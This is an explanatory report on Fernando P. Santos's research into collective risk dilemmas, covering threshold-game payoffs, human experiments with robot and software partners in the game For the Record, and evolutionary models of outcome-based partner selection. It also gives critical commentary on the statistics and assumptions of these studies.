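# Fernando P. Santos on collective risk dilemmas and choosing partners by past group success

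## The collective risk dilemma and why Santos studies it

A collective risk dilemma is a game in which every member of a group risks a loss unless enough of them contribute to preventing it. Researchers devised it with climate change in mind. Cutting emissions costs a country money, the cuts avert disaster only if enough countries make them, and a country that does nothing enjoys the same safe climate as the rest. Group hunting has the same structure, and so does vaccination, where a disease stops spreading once enough people are vaccinated. Each member would like the others to contribute, but if they all wait, everyone may lose.

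Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam. He took his doctorate in Lisbon in 2018 under three supervisors, one of whom, Francisco C. Santos, appears often in this report. In his research statement, *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems*, Santos (2023) says he wants to understand how small-scale interactions and incentives shape the long-run behaviour of agents that adapt to one another. He also wants to design "prosocial" AI, meaning systems whose members make sacrifices to benefit others. According to his Prosocial Dynamics Lab, this is harder when each agent learns for itself and pursues its own payoff, because the designer then controls only the rules of interaction and learning and cannot simply program the agents to cooperate. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, also proposed machines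 that would make people more cooperative.

### The rules, and when it pays to pay

A group has N members, each with an endowment b. Each member either cooperates, paying a cost c towards the shared goal, or defects and pays nothing. If at least M members cooperate, the group succeeds and everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses it with probability r, the risk. In the usual formulas, a defector expects b in a successful group and (1 − r)b in a failed one, and a cooperator expects c less in either case. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses these formulas.

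With b = 10, c = 2, N = 7, M = 4 and a risk of 0.5, a member's best choice depends on how many of the other six contribute.

| Other members who pay | Expected payoff from paying | Expected payoff from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 8 | 10 |

Contributing is the better choice only in the middle row, where the member's own contribution brings the group to the threshold. There, a member who contributes keeps b − c for certain, while one who doesn't expects (1 − r)b, so contributing is better when r exceeds c/b, here 0.2. In the other two rows, the contribution doesn't change whether the group reaches the threshold, and it leaves the member 2 worse off.

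Defection is therefore not always the best reply, as it is in the better-known prisoner's dilemma and linear public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The linear public goods game extends this conflict to groups. Members pay into a pool, the pool grows by a fixed factor, and everyone shares it equally, so no member's contribution is ever decisive. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the factor as larger than one but smaller than N, which means contributors each get back less from their own contribution than they paid in.

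The difference is easy to miss, because within any one group of the threshold game a defector still earns 2 more than a cooperator. But a player deciding whether to pay compares its own payoffs from paying and not paying, not its payoff with another member's, so Francisco C. Santos and Pacheco (2011) go too far in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* when they infer from that gap that rational players of a single round would defect. With r above 0.2, any arrangement in which exactly four of the seven members pay is stable, because no payer gains by stopping and no defector gains by starting. There are 35 such arrangements. Universal defection is also stable but much worse, since at a risk of 0.5 the seven members together expect 35 if nobody pays and 62 if four do. The group therefore has to settle who pays as well as resist the temptation not to pay.

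### What people did with real money

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) ran the founding experiment, reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same set-up as its baseline, describes the design. Six people received €40 each and played ten rounds, contributing €0, €2 or €4 in each. If the group's contributions reached €120, the members kept the rest of their money and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If not, they lost their savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

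Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent.

An equal share of the target was €20, half of each person's money. At 10 per cent risk, members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each, so giving up on the target was sensible. At 50 per cent, they could expect to keep €20, the same as if everyone paid an equal share and met the target. At 90 per cent, they could expect only €4, yet five of the ten groups still narrowly missed the target. Ten groups per treatment is a small sample, but weak incentives don't easily explain those five failures. Members also had to trust one another to make up the sum over ten rounds.

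People also need to know where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of a known threshold made collective action "virtually assured", a more optimistic result than Milinski and colleagues obtained. When the threshold's location was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed. This fits the table above, because members who do not know M cannot tell whether they are in the middle row.

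### A population that copies success

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread through a population. Each individual has a strategy, meets others in groups, and tends to copy those who earn more. The theory does not assume that players work out their best reply. Santos and Pacheco brought this method to the collective risk dilemma, and Fernando P. Santos later used it to study partner selection.

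Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose groups form at random. Cooperators spread when their average payoff, f_C, exceeds that of defectors, f_D. With c as an absolute amount (Santos and Pacheco write it as a fraction of b), the difference is

f_C − f_D = Γ(x) · r · b − c

where Γ(x) is the probability that exactly M − 1 of a member's N − 1 partners cooperate. This is the middle row of the table again, weighted by how often it comes up. A contribution always costs c, and it saves r · b only when it is decisive.

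In the example, Γ(x) = 20x³(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.3125 when half the population cooperates. Cooperation can sustain itself only if 0.3125 × r exceeds 0.2, which requires a risk above 0.64. This is much higher than the 0.2 that was enough for a member who knew its contribution would decide the outcome. At the maximum risk, r = 1, cooperators die out if fewer than about 31 per cent of the population cooperate. If more than that cooperate and there are some defectors, the population settles at about 69 per cent cooperators, and about 86 per cent of randomly formed groups reach the threshold.

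Santos and Pacheco found that cooperators always disappear without risk. With enough risk, the population can reach a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, but it must first cross a barrier. Higher risk lowers the barrier and raises the share of cooperators in the mixture. A higher threshold M raises both, so cooperation is harder to start but more widespread once it has started. In a population of 50, with occasional errors and random changes of strategy, chance could carry the population over the barrier. At high risk, cooperators prevailed most of the time, whatever the population's initial mix of strategies.

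Small groups also sustained more cooperation than large ones when Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4 to 48 members, both with the threshold fixed at two and with it set at half the group. In the second case, this follows from the formula, because even at the most favourable mix of strategies, the chance of being decisive falls from 0.44 in a group of four to about 0.12 in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco therefore suggest that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. The model supports that only in part, because each of its groups faces its own disaster and can avert it alone, whereas a region that cuts its emissions remains exposed to everyone else's. Santos and Pacheco call the model a "bare metaphor" and note that real parties choose how much to give, not just whether to give.

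### Who pays for the carrot and the stick?

If risk alone does not secure cooperation, the usual remedies are to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Either can make cooperation the more profitable choice, but someone has to pay for the punishment or reward. In the standard model of peer punishment, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) describes, a punisher contributes like any cooperator and then pays an extra cost to fine each defector in the group. A cooperator who leaves the fining to others benefits from better behaviour without paying that cost. Enforcement is itself a public good that people can free-ride on, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

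Punishing the non-punishers does not fully solve the problem. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) points out that once the defectors have gone there is nobody to punish, so punishers and ordinary cooperators behave identically. Ordinary cooperators may then take over by chance, and defectors can return because nobody punishes them any more. A permanent institution avoids this problem because it can identify who has not contributed to its upkeep even when nobody is defecting, but it needs that upkeep all the time.

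Góis, Fernando P. Santos and colleagues (2019) asked whether bonuses or fines work better in the collective risk dilemma. They gave each group a fixed budget to spend on bonuses shared among its cooperators, fines shared among its defectors, or both. Bonuses mainly lowered the initial barrier to cooperation, because each cooperator receives a large share when there are few of them. Fines hardly changed that barrier, but they raised the level at which cooperation settled, because the penalty falls heavily on the last few defectors. Used alone, bonuses did better at low risk and fines at high risk. The best policy used bonuses first and switched to fines once cooperation was well established.

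*The carrot and the stick in climate action*, a plain-language account of the study, concludes that policymakers should concentrate on offering good rewards. The results support this for low thresholds, where rewards alone came close to the best switching policy. But in the hardest case, a demanding threshold combined with low risk, groups needed both rewards and penalties. The model also assumes that the institution already has a budget. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could change if individuals had to decide whether to fund the institution, which is the second-order problem again.

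### Refusing to play

A cheaper remedy is to avoid defectors by declining to join any group that contains someone with a record of defecting. Fernando P. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) studied this option in *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas* because it needs neither a sanctioning body nor members willing to pay to fine others. However, an agent still has to know who the defectors are, and when it declines to join, it gives up whatever the group would have earned.

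Earlier research suggested that letting players opt out of interactions could help cooperation. Mor and Rosenschein had found that letting players leave a repeated prisoner's dilemma favoured cooperative strategies. Ghang and Nowak had shown that cooperation could evolve when players used reputations to turn down defectors, provided they interacted often enough. In the linear public goods game, Hauert and colleagues had found that the option to sit out was enough to set off cycles that kept defection from becoming permanent. But Santos and colleagues observed that research on avoiding defectors had covered only two-player games and groups with linear payoffs.

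How much players contribute can depend on how the risk falls as contributions rise. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) compared different cases. When the risk falls in a straight line, two players each settle on giving a third of their endowment, and this amount shrinks towards zero as the group grows. When the risk drops in a single step, a group of any finite size can keep its contributions at the level where the drop occurs, provided the risk is high enough.

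The difference between linear and threshold games matters just as much to an agent choosing its partners. Suppose seven people play a linear game in which each contribution of 2 grows to 6 before the group shares it. Replacing one defector with a cooperator then gives every other member about 0.86 more, however many cooperators the group already has. In the threshold game with M = 4, a cooperator earns 8 whether the group has three defectors or none, so an agent that refuses the mixed group gives up a success to wait for a group in which it would earn no more. With only three cooperators the group fails, and at a risk of 0.5 the cooperators' expected payoff drops to 3. An agent that refuses every group containing a defector treats this failing group and the successful one alike. Accepting every group also has a drawback. Whenever a mixed group succeeds, its defectors earn 10 and its cooperators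 8, and in a population that copies success, that gap helps defection spread.

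## How winning or losing changes the partners people choose

People seem to fall somewhere between refusing every group that contains a defector and accepting every group, depending partly on how their last group did. The evidence comes from two experiments with For the Record, a computer game in which one person forms a band with two artificial players.

### A band, five albums and two kinds of dice

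Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019), including Fernando P. Santos, present the game in *For The Record* as a way to study cooperation between people and machines. The band has three members, each with an instrument skill and a marketing skill. A skill's level is the number of six-sided dice the member rolls for it. For every album, the members roll their instrument dice and add up the results. A roll of 20-sided dice then sets the total that the market demands. If the album reaches that total, each member earns money by rolling their own marketing dice, and otherwise nobody earns anything.

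Between albums, each member adds one die to either their instrument skill or their marketing skill. An instrument die helps the whole band, so choosing it counts as cooperation. A marketing die raises only that member's income from successful albums, so choosing it counts as defection. After a third failed album, the band collapses and everyone loses all the money they have made.

The market's roll uses two dice for each of the first three albums, averaging 21, and three dice for each of the last two, averaging 31.5. By the fifth album, a member who has always cooperated rolls five instrument dice, which average 17.5, while one who has always defected still has only the starting die, which averages 3.5. One cooperator and two defectors average 24.5 together, well below the market's 31.5, while two cooperators and one defector average 38.5. In the notation of the collective risk dilemma, the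 group size N is 3 and the number of cooperators needed, M, is 2.

This threshold is not exact, because the market's demand and the album's total both depend on dice rolls. With fair dice, the fifth album's prospects are as follows.

| Members who have always cooperated | Average album total | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 38.5 | 74% |
| 3 | 52.5 | 96% |

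The second cooperator makes by far the biggest difference to a group's chance of success. In both experiments, the human player had one partner who always cooperated and one who always defected, so if the dice had been fair, the human's choices would have decided whether the group was likely to reach the threshold.

Cooperating is also expensive. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020), in *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas*, calculate that if the fifth album succeeds, a constant defector can expect 17.5 from it (in thousands of imaginary dollars) and a constant cooperator only 3.5. Cooperating therefore costs 14 of the 17.5, or 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier seven-player example. The threat of collapse is a selfish player's main reason to hesitate before defecting. On the fifth album alone, a selfish player with one cooperating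 and one defecting partner would do better to have defected throughout, since a 28 per cent chance of 17.5 is worth about 5 and a 74 per cent chance of 3.5 only about 2.6.

### After a loss, almost nobody wanted the defector

In the first experiment, described in *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) recruited 70 people at the offices of a large energy company. Fernando P. Santos was not a co-author. Each person played at a touch screen beside two talking robotic heads, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. Both robots had the same manner, encouraging the team and reacting to its results with joy or sadness.

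The players did not know that the researchers had scripted every roll of the dice. Each band's first four albums failed, succeeded, failed and succeeded. The fifth album succeeded for half the players and failed for the other half. That was the third failure, so the losing players' bands collapsed and they lost their earnings. Both halves had the same results until the fifth album, so that album is the most likely cause of any difference in what they did next.

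Each person then chose one of the two robots as a partner for a hypothetical future game. Among the losers, 34 chose the cooperator and one chose the defector. Among the winners, 21 chose the cooperator and 14 the defector. If winning or losing made no difference to the choice, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times (chi-squared = 14.339, p < 0.001). Correia and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the cooperator whether they won or lost, and concluded that the results only partly supported this.

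Participants' other answers suggest why losing mattered. On a scale from 1 to 7, losers rated the defector's strategy at 5.4 as a cause of the result, well above luck (3.5), their own strategy (3.3) and the cooperator's strategy (2.7). Winners gave no clear answer about who deserved the credit. Losers also rated the cooperator as more competent than the defector (4.9 to 3.6), while winners' competence ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Both winners and losers found the cooperator warmer and the defector more discomforting. Winners apparently noticed the difference between the robots but had less reason to hold it against the defector.

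Losers judged their own part in the loss leniently. Only eight of the 70 participants cooperated at all four opportunities, and 41 defected at least twice, so most of the people who turned the defector down had defected at least once themselves.

### Were the winners indifferent?

In their first paper on the subject, Santos and colleagues concluded from the robot study that people who had succeeded chose cooperators and defectors "alike", but the data don't establish this. Winners may have been indifferent, since a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 24 per cent of the time if they had no preference. But they may also have had a fairly strong preference for the cooperator, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of winners who would choose the cooperator runs from about 44 to 74 per cent.

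Thirty-five people are too few to establish whether winners prefer the cooperator. At least 24 would have had to choose the cooperator for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If 60 per cent of all winners preferred the cooperator, an experiment of this size would fail to detect that preference about four times in five. The reported effect size, 0.040, makes the preference look smaller than it was because it is the chi-squared value divided by the number of people. The usual measure is the square root of that figure, 0.2.

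The evidence that winners and losers choose differently is much stronger than the evidence that winners are indifferent. The cooperator's share was 60 per cent among winners and 97 per cent among losers, and that difference holds whether or not the winners were exactly indifferent.

### The online experiment

For the 2020 paper, Santos and colleagues ran a second experiment without robots. They recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had them play For the Record with one cooperating and one defecting software agent. Scripted dice again decided who won. Afterwards the researchers checked whether participants had paid attention to the rules and could report how each agent had played, and only 41 passed.

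Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to join each of three hypothetical pairs of players. They knew only how those players had invested their skill points in an earlier game. Ratings gave the researchers a finer measure than a choice between two robots, because people could rate one team above another without rejecting either.

| Defectors in the pair | Winners' average rating | Losers' average rating | Difference between winners and losers |
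|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.05 | 6.79 | p = 0.021 |
| One | 4.05 | 2.26 | p < 0.001 |
| Two | 1.64 | 1.16 | not significant |

As Santos and colleagues had predicted, people were less willing to join a team the more defectors it had. This was true of both winners and losers, and each decrease in willingness was significant.

They had also predicted that losers would be keener than winners on a team without defectors. The ratings support this, but less strongly. Both groups rated such a team near the top of the scale, and the p-value of 0.021 would narrowly fail a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment that lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017 for three comparisons.

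The results only partly supported the prediction that winners would be more willing than losers to join teams with defectors. Winners were clearly more willing to join teams with one defector, with ratings almost 1.8 points higher than losers'. With two defectors the difference was not significant, but both groups' ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that there was little room for a difference.

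The odds set by the dice may explain why a winner might accept one defector but hesitate at two. If the participant always cooperates, a band with one defector has a 74 per cent chance of success with its fifth album, and a band with two has a 28 per cent chance. Losers were therefore unenthusiastic about a band with one defector, though it could well have succeeded. But its chances depended on how often the participant cooperated. The average player in these experiments cooperated a little more than twice in four opportunities, and if the participant cooperates only twice, that band's chance of success falls to about even.

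A team without defectors also appeals to such a player because a participant with two constant cooperators as partners can defect throughout and the fifth album still has a 74 per cent chance of success. Choosing cooperative partners therefore doesn't prove that a player wants to cooperate.

### More tolerant, but not carefree

The data give little support for the "carefree winners" in the paper's title. Winners rated a team with one defector two points lower than a team with none (p = 0.006), at the midpoint of the scale, and they rated a team with two defectors almost as low as losers did. Success made them more tolerant of a single defector, but they remained selective, whereas the outcome-based cooperator in the evolutionary model is willing to play with anyone after a success.

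Direct choices between partners support the same conclusion. *The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) compares the robot study's participants with 41 online players, apparently the same 41 whose ratings appear above. When these players had to choose one of their two agents for a future game, 40 chose the cooperator. Since 22 of the 41 had won, at least 21 of the 22 winners preferred the cooperator, compared with 21 of 35 in the robot study.

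Correia and colleagues suspect that the robots' gaze and facial expressions drew attention away from how they played. That is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the groups from different places, and the online group included only people who could recall the agents' strategies. Almost everyone online chose the cooperator, so neither the near-even split among winners nor the effect of losing on this choice recurred. The evidence that outcomes mattered online comes from the ratings.

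### How far to trust the difference

The attention checks removed 49 of the 90 online participants. Dropping people who hadn't noticed the defector is reasonable, since they could hardly react to it, but losing may affect who notices. If people who lose look for someone to blame, as the blame ratings suggest, some inattentive players may have passed the checks only because they lost. The remaining winners and losers would then not be comparable, even if chance had made the two groups comparable at the start. Santos and colleagues do not report how many of the excluded players had won.

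Participants also received the same reward whether their group succeeded or failed: $4 online and a cinema ticket in the robot study. But in the original climate experiment by Milinski and colleagues, a group that missed its target could lose real savings. It isn't clear how real stakes would affect people's choices here. They might make losers even warier, or make winners less relaxed about a partner who puts their earnings at risk.

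The choices were hypothetical too, and nobody could choose to stay out. Participants in the robot study had to pick one of two robots, and the online players only rated how much they would like to join each team. Someone who rates a team 2 out of 7 may still join it if they would otherwise earn nothing. Neither experiment included the loss that comes with refusing a group in the evolutionary model.

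A more basic problem is that every participant had just played with exactly one defector, so the hypothetical pair with one defector would recreate the kind of group they had just left. Winners had seen such a group succeed, and losers had seen one fail. The gap in their ratings may therefore reflect what they had learned about that mix of players, rather than failure making people stricter about defectors in general. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting some groups made up only of cooperators fail through bad luck. If failure itself makes people stricter, those players should also turn against defectors, even though no defector contributed to their loss. Santos and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call for experiments with no defectors or more than one.

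Other experiments have separated a partner's intentions from the results more clearly. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) had one player choose one of two dice and roll it to divide $4. One die usually produced an even split and the other usually gave the roller everything, but either could produce either result. The second player decided, for each combination of die and result, whether to stay with the roller for another round or switch to someone new. Of 31 people, 24 based the decision on which die the roller chose, and only eight considered the result. A selfish choice of die also did not count more heavily against the roller when the result was bad.

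If people always chose partners this way, a band's collapse should hardly have changed their view of a defector whose every move they had watched. But *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (2024) reports a different pattern in another experiment that separated intentions from results. People rejected partners for both selfish intentions and unequal results, and selfish intentions mattered more when the result was unequal. Similarly, in *For the Record*, people objected more strongly to the defector after losing. The findings of the experiments that separated intentions from results conflict, so it is unclear how general the effect is. In *For the Record*, moreover, the whole band shared the result, including the person judging the others.

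Santos and colleagues also state that the robot study inspired their evolutionary model. The model may therefore explain why people would behave as those 70 participants did, but their behaviour cannot also be used to test it. The online experiment came later and could have contradicted the expected pattern, so it is stronger evidence. Even so, anyone could have made the same predictions from the robot results alone, without a model. A more demanding test, of the kind Santos and colleagues propose, would vary the cost of cooperation and the number of cooperators a group needs, because the model predicts that these determine when outcome-based partner selection does well.

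## Why refusing defectors only after a failure can pay

The experiments suggest that people become warier of defectors after a loss, but they don't show whether this helps them. Santos and colleagues studied that question with an evolutionary model in which agents meet in groups and copy those who earn more. Under three of the four strategies, agents always contribute and differ only in which partners they accept.

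| Strategy | Contributes? | Joins a group with a defector after a success? | Joins one after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome-based cooperator (OC) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict cooperator (SC) | Yes | No | No |
| Defector (D) | No | Yes | Yes |

Agents know their partners' strategies before they play, and if any agent refuses to play, the game is called off and everyone gets 0. The payoffs differ slightly from those of the basic game. Every member gains a benefit b if the group succeeds and loses a penalty p if it fails, and cooperators give up c in both cases. With b = 10, c = 2 and p = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

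| | Group succeeds | Group fails | Someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Defector | 10 | −2 | 0 |

A cooperator therefore does best to join only the groups that will succeed, whether or not they include defectors. SC misses many of these groups, and C also joins groups that fail. OC uses its last result as a rough guide to whether the next group will succeed.

### Average payoffs

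Suppose a population of Z agents contains k SCs, l Cs and d = Z − k − l Ds, and groups of N form at random. An SC plays only when all its partners cooperate, and such groups always succeed. Its average payoff, or fitness, is therefore

f_SC = (b − c) · ch(k + l − 1, N − 1) / ch(Z − 1, N − 1)

where ch(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m agents from n. A C earns the same from those groups, and it also plays in groups that mix Cs and Ds, as long as they contain no SC:

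f_C = f_SC + Σ π_C(i + 1) · ch(l − 1, i) · ch(d, N − 1 − i) / ch(Z − 1, N − 1), for i from 0 to N − 2

Here i is the number of Cs among the agent's partners. The payoff π_C(i + 1) is b − c if i + 1 is at least M, and −p − c if it is not. For a defector, the formula is

f_D = Σ π_D(i) · ch(l, i) · ch(d − 1, N − 1 − i) / ch(Z − 1, N − 1), for i from 0 to N − 1

where π_D(i) is b if i is at least M and −p otherwise. These formulas come from the 2020 paper. The 2019 version counted some all-cooperator groups twice and spared defectors the penalty when their group fell one cooperator short.

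An OC acts like an SC after a failure and like a C otherwise, so Santos and colleagues treat it as a mixture of the two. In a population of l OCs, k SCs and d Ds, an OC's chance of losing is

u = Σ ch(l − 1, i) · ch(d, N − 1 − i) / ch(Z − 1, N − 1), for i from 0 to M − 2

This is the chance that the group contains no SC to stop the game and too few OCs to win it. The model then counts u · l of the OCs as SCs and the rest as Cs, works out f_SC and f_C for that population, and averages them:

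f_OC = u · f_SC + (1 − u) · f_C

When OCs share the population with Cs instead of SCs, the Cs also count towards the threshold in u.

Because f_OC is an average, an OC can never earn more than both an SC and a C would in the same population. If cooperators gain on average from groups that mix cooperators with defectors, C does best and SC worst. If they lose, the order reverses. A cooperator breaks even when these mixed groups succeed with probability (p + c)/(b + p), which is one in three with the values above. OC's advantage is that u changes with the population, so OCs are mostly strict where defectors are common and mostly tolerant where they are rare.

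The averaging is only an approximation. By definition, an OC that has lost should stay strict until it next wins. In the formula, it is strict with probability u each time it considers a group, regardless of earlier refusals. With 50 OCs, 50 defectors, N = 7 and M = 4, u is about 0.35. An OC that had lost would then accept only all-cooperator groups, which it would meet about once in 80 draws, so an OC that followed the definition would be much stricter than the formula implies. In the 2020 paper's simulations, each OC does keep its last result until its next game, and OC was common there too.

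### How strategies spread

At each step, one randomly chosen agent compares itself with another. If its strategy is X and the other's is Y, it copies the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β(f_X − f_Y)))

The parameter β sets how much payoffs matter, and Santos and colleagues use β = 1. At this value, an agent copies an equally successful one half the time, one that earns 2 more about 88 per cent of the time, and one that earns 2 less about 12 per cent of the time. With probability μ = 0.01, the agent skips the comparison and switches to another strategy at random. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used similar sampling and copying formulas to study which language models would spread in a collective risk dilemma.

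The gradient of selection is the probability that a strategy gains an agent at the next step minus the probability that it loses one, so it shows which way the population tends to move. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each possible mix of strategies over the long run. With 100 agents and three strategies, there are 5,151 possible mixes. The distribution does not depend on the starting point, because random switching eventually takes the population from any mix to any other.

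### Each kind of cooperator against defectors

With Z = 100, N = 7 and M = 4, strictness greatly reduces a cooperator's payoff. If half the agents are SCs and the rest are defectors, an SC is in an all-cooperator group only 1.25 per cent of the time and earns 0.10 on average. With 90 SCs, those figures rise to 52 per cent and 4.15. An OC in a population of 90 OCs and 10 defectors earns 7.97, because nearly all the groups that an SC would refuse go on to succeed.

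SC still beats D in every mix of the two, because defectors never share in a success when all the cooperators are strict. A single SC among 99 defectors refuses every group and gets 0. The defectors play one another, fail, and average about −1.9. A defector that compares itself with the SC therefore copies it 87 per cent of the time. A single C in the same position would join every group and get −4, and a defector would copy it only 12 per cent of the time.

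The lone SC's advantage depends on refusal carrying no penalty. If calling off the game brought the same penalty as failing, the SC and the defectors would all get −2, and selection would favour neither. That assumption is more natural for climate change, since a country that stays out of an agreement still suffers if the climate deteriorates.

According to the formulas, Cs face much the same barrier as in the basic game. Their numbers fall if there are fewer than about 30 of them and otherwise settle at about 70. OCs face no such barrier because, when they are rare, they lose nearly all their games and so refuse defectors as SCs do. Once they are common, they win most of their games and tolerate defectors, and the population settles at about 72 OCs and 28 defectors. Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of eight with M = 5, where Cs could not invade a population of defectors,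 SCs took over almost completely, and OCs came to coexist with defectors.

This coexistence is less efficient than they suggest. They call it efficient because groups often succeed without everyone contributing, but at the balance of 72 and 28, OCs and defectors both earn about 5.7, whereas everyone would earn 8 if all 100 agents cooperated. An SC population would not stay at 8 either, because random switching keeps producing defectors, and just five of them would bring the SCs down to 5.8.

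### When strict and outcome-based cooperators compete

SC does best against defectors when no other cooperators are present, but OCs can still displace it. The payoffs in populations with ten defectors, again with N = 7 and M = 4, suggest how.

| Population | SC earns | OC earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 SC, 10 D | 4.15 | none present | 0.00 |
| 45 SC, 45 OC, 10 D | 4.15 | 4.28 | 0.22 |
| 90 OC, 10 D | none present | 7.97 | 9.85 |

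When SCs and OCs are equally common, most groups with a defector also contain an SC, which calls off the game. Tolerating defectors therefore earns the OCs only 0.13 more, but that is enough for them to spread slowly. As SCs become rarer, more of the mixed groups play and succeed, and the OCs' advantage grows. Defectors benefit too. By the time the SCs are gone, defectors earn more than the OCs and start to spread.

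Santos and colleagues found that, in groups of eight, OCs were widespread most of the time when M was 4 or 6, but defectors prevailed when M was low. Groups can meet a low threshold even with many defectors, so OCs rarely lose and therefore rarely refuse anyone. When M = 1, an OC never loses, so it behaves exactly like a C.

But defectors can prevail while most groups still succeed. With M = 1, N = 7 and no SCs, the formulas give an equilibrium of about 25 cooperators and 75 defectors, and about 88 per cent of random groups still contain the one cooperator they need. We therefore can't infer how often groups succeed from how common OC is.

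OC generally did better as M rose, until every member had to contribute (M = N). At that point any group with a defector fails, so an agent can only lose money by tolerating defectors, and SC was slightly more common than OC.

Santos and colleagues varied the cost of cooperating, c, in groups of seven and found that OC had its clearest lead over SC when c was low, and over C when c was high. The break-even point explains both results. With b = 10 and p = 2, a cooperator needs a mixed group to succeed at least 33 per cent of the time if c is 2, and 58 per cent of the time if c is 5. Mixed groups are therefore worth joining when c is low, which counts against SC, but failure does more harm when c is high, which counts against C.

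### A cycle with unconditional cooperators

When OC, C and D compete, none of them wins permanently. Santos and colleagues describe a cycle in groups of eight with M = 6 and c = 5. While defectors are common, OCs do better than Cs because they refuse many of the groups that would fail. This reduces the number of defectors. Once defectors are rare, OCs hardly ever lose, so they behave almost exactly like Cs. Cs then have a slight advantage, because an OC that has recently lost may turn down a group that would have succeeded.

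Cs therefore begin to replace OCs. Cs benefit when OCs clear the population of defectors, but they avoid the losses that come from refusing groups, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. But a population with many Cs rarely turns defectors away, so defectors return and more groups fail. Once defectors are common, being selective is profitable again, so OCs can recover without an outside institution.

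### The experiments tested an unfavourable case

In the model, people have the least reason to prefer OC to SC when the cost of cooperating is high, and in *For the Record* that cost is 80 per cent of the benefit. With b = 10, p = 2 and a cost of 8, a cooperator should join mixed groups only if they succeed at least 83 per cent of the time. Even with no penalty for failure, the threshold would be 80 per cent. A band with two constant cooperators and one defector has a 74 per cent chance of success with its fifth album, so under the model a cooperator should refuse the defector after a success as well as after a failure.

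The band's high threshold of two cooperators out of three should favour OC, but an expensive contribution is still not worthwhile in a group that fails too often.

The game's payoffs also differ from the model's. In the model, a cooperator whose group fails still loses c, but in *For the Record* a failed album leaves both cooperators and defectors with nothing. Unless the band is close to collapse, a cooperator loses nothing by working with a defector, so tolerating defectors makes more sense than the cost ratio suggests. But for the same reason, cooperators also gain less by refusing defectors after a failure, which is the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

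The online experiment in the 2020 paper used the same game, so it did not test other values of c and M, as Santos and colleagues had called for in their 2019 paper. Neither paper explains why people would follow an outcome-based rule in conditions where a stricter rule does better in the model.

### Why not count the cooperators?

The formulas assume that agents can identify their partners' strategies. An agent with that ability could count the cooperators among its partners instead of relying on its last result. With M = 4, it would join whenever at least three of its partners were cooperators and refuse otherwise, so it would avoid every failure without turning down any success.

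If 50 of the 100 agents cooperate, and all 50 are Cs except one newcomer, the newcomer would earn about 5.2 by counting, compared with 3.8 as a C, 2.4 as an OC and 0.1 as an SC. Counting would not get rid of defectors, since they would still earn 10 in every successful group while the counters earned 8. A population of only counters and defectors would balance at about 69 counters, close to the figure for OCs, but no group containing a counter would ever play and fail.

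Santos and colleagues give a partial answer. They compare OC with SC on equal terms, and in the 2020 paper they say that both need to anticipate the action of at least one defector. An agent that knows only that a defector is present can't count the defectors, so its last result gives it useful information about how common they are. This justifies the comparison, but it limits the result to agents that can tell whether a group contains defectors but not how many.

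They also suggest strategies that respond to the number of cooperators as a possible extension, citing Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012), who studied reciprocity towards whole groups in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) tested every possible rule of this kind against the others. The most successful rule was to cooperate only after a round in which everyone had cooperated or nobody had. Agents could have used the exact count but did well with a rule that mostly ignored it, which lends some support to simple strategies like OC. But that game had linear payoffs, so success did not depend on reaching a particular number of cooperators.

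In the collective risk dilemma, M is that number. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (2023) uses it in a later model, where some agents start as defectors and decide whether to cooperate in later rounds partly by whether the number of cooperators exceeded the collective goal in earlier ones. These agents use the count to decide whether to contribute, not to choose whom they play with.

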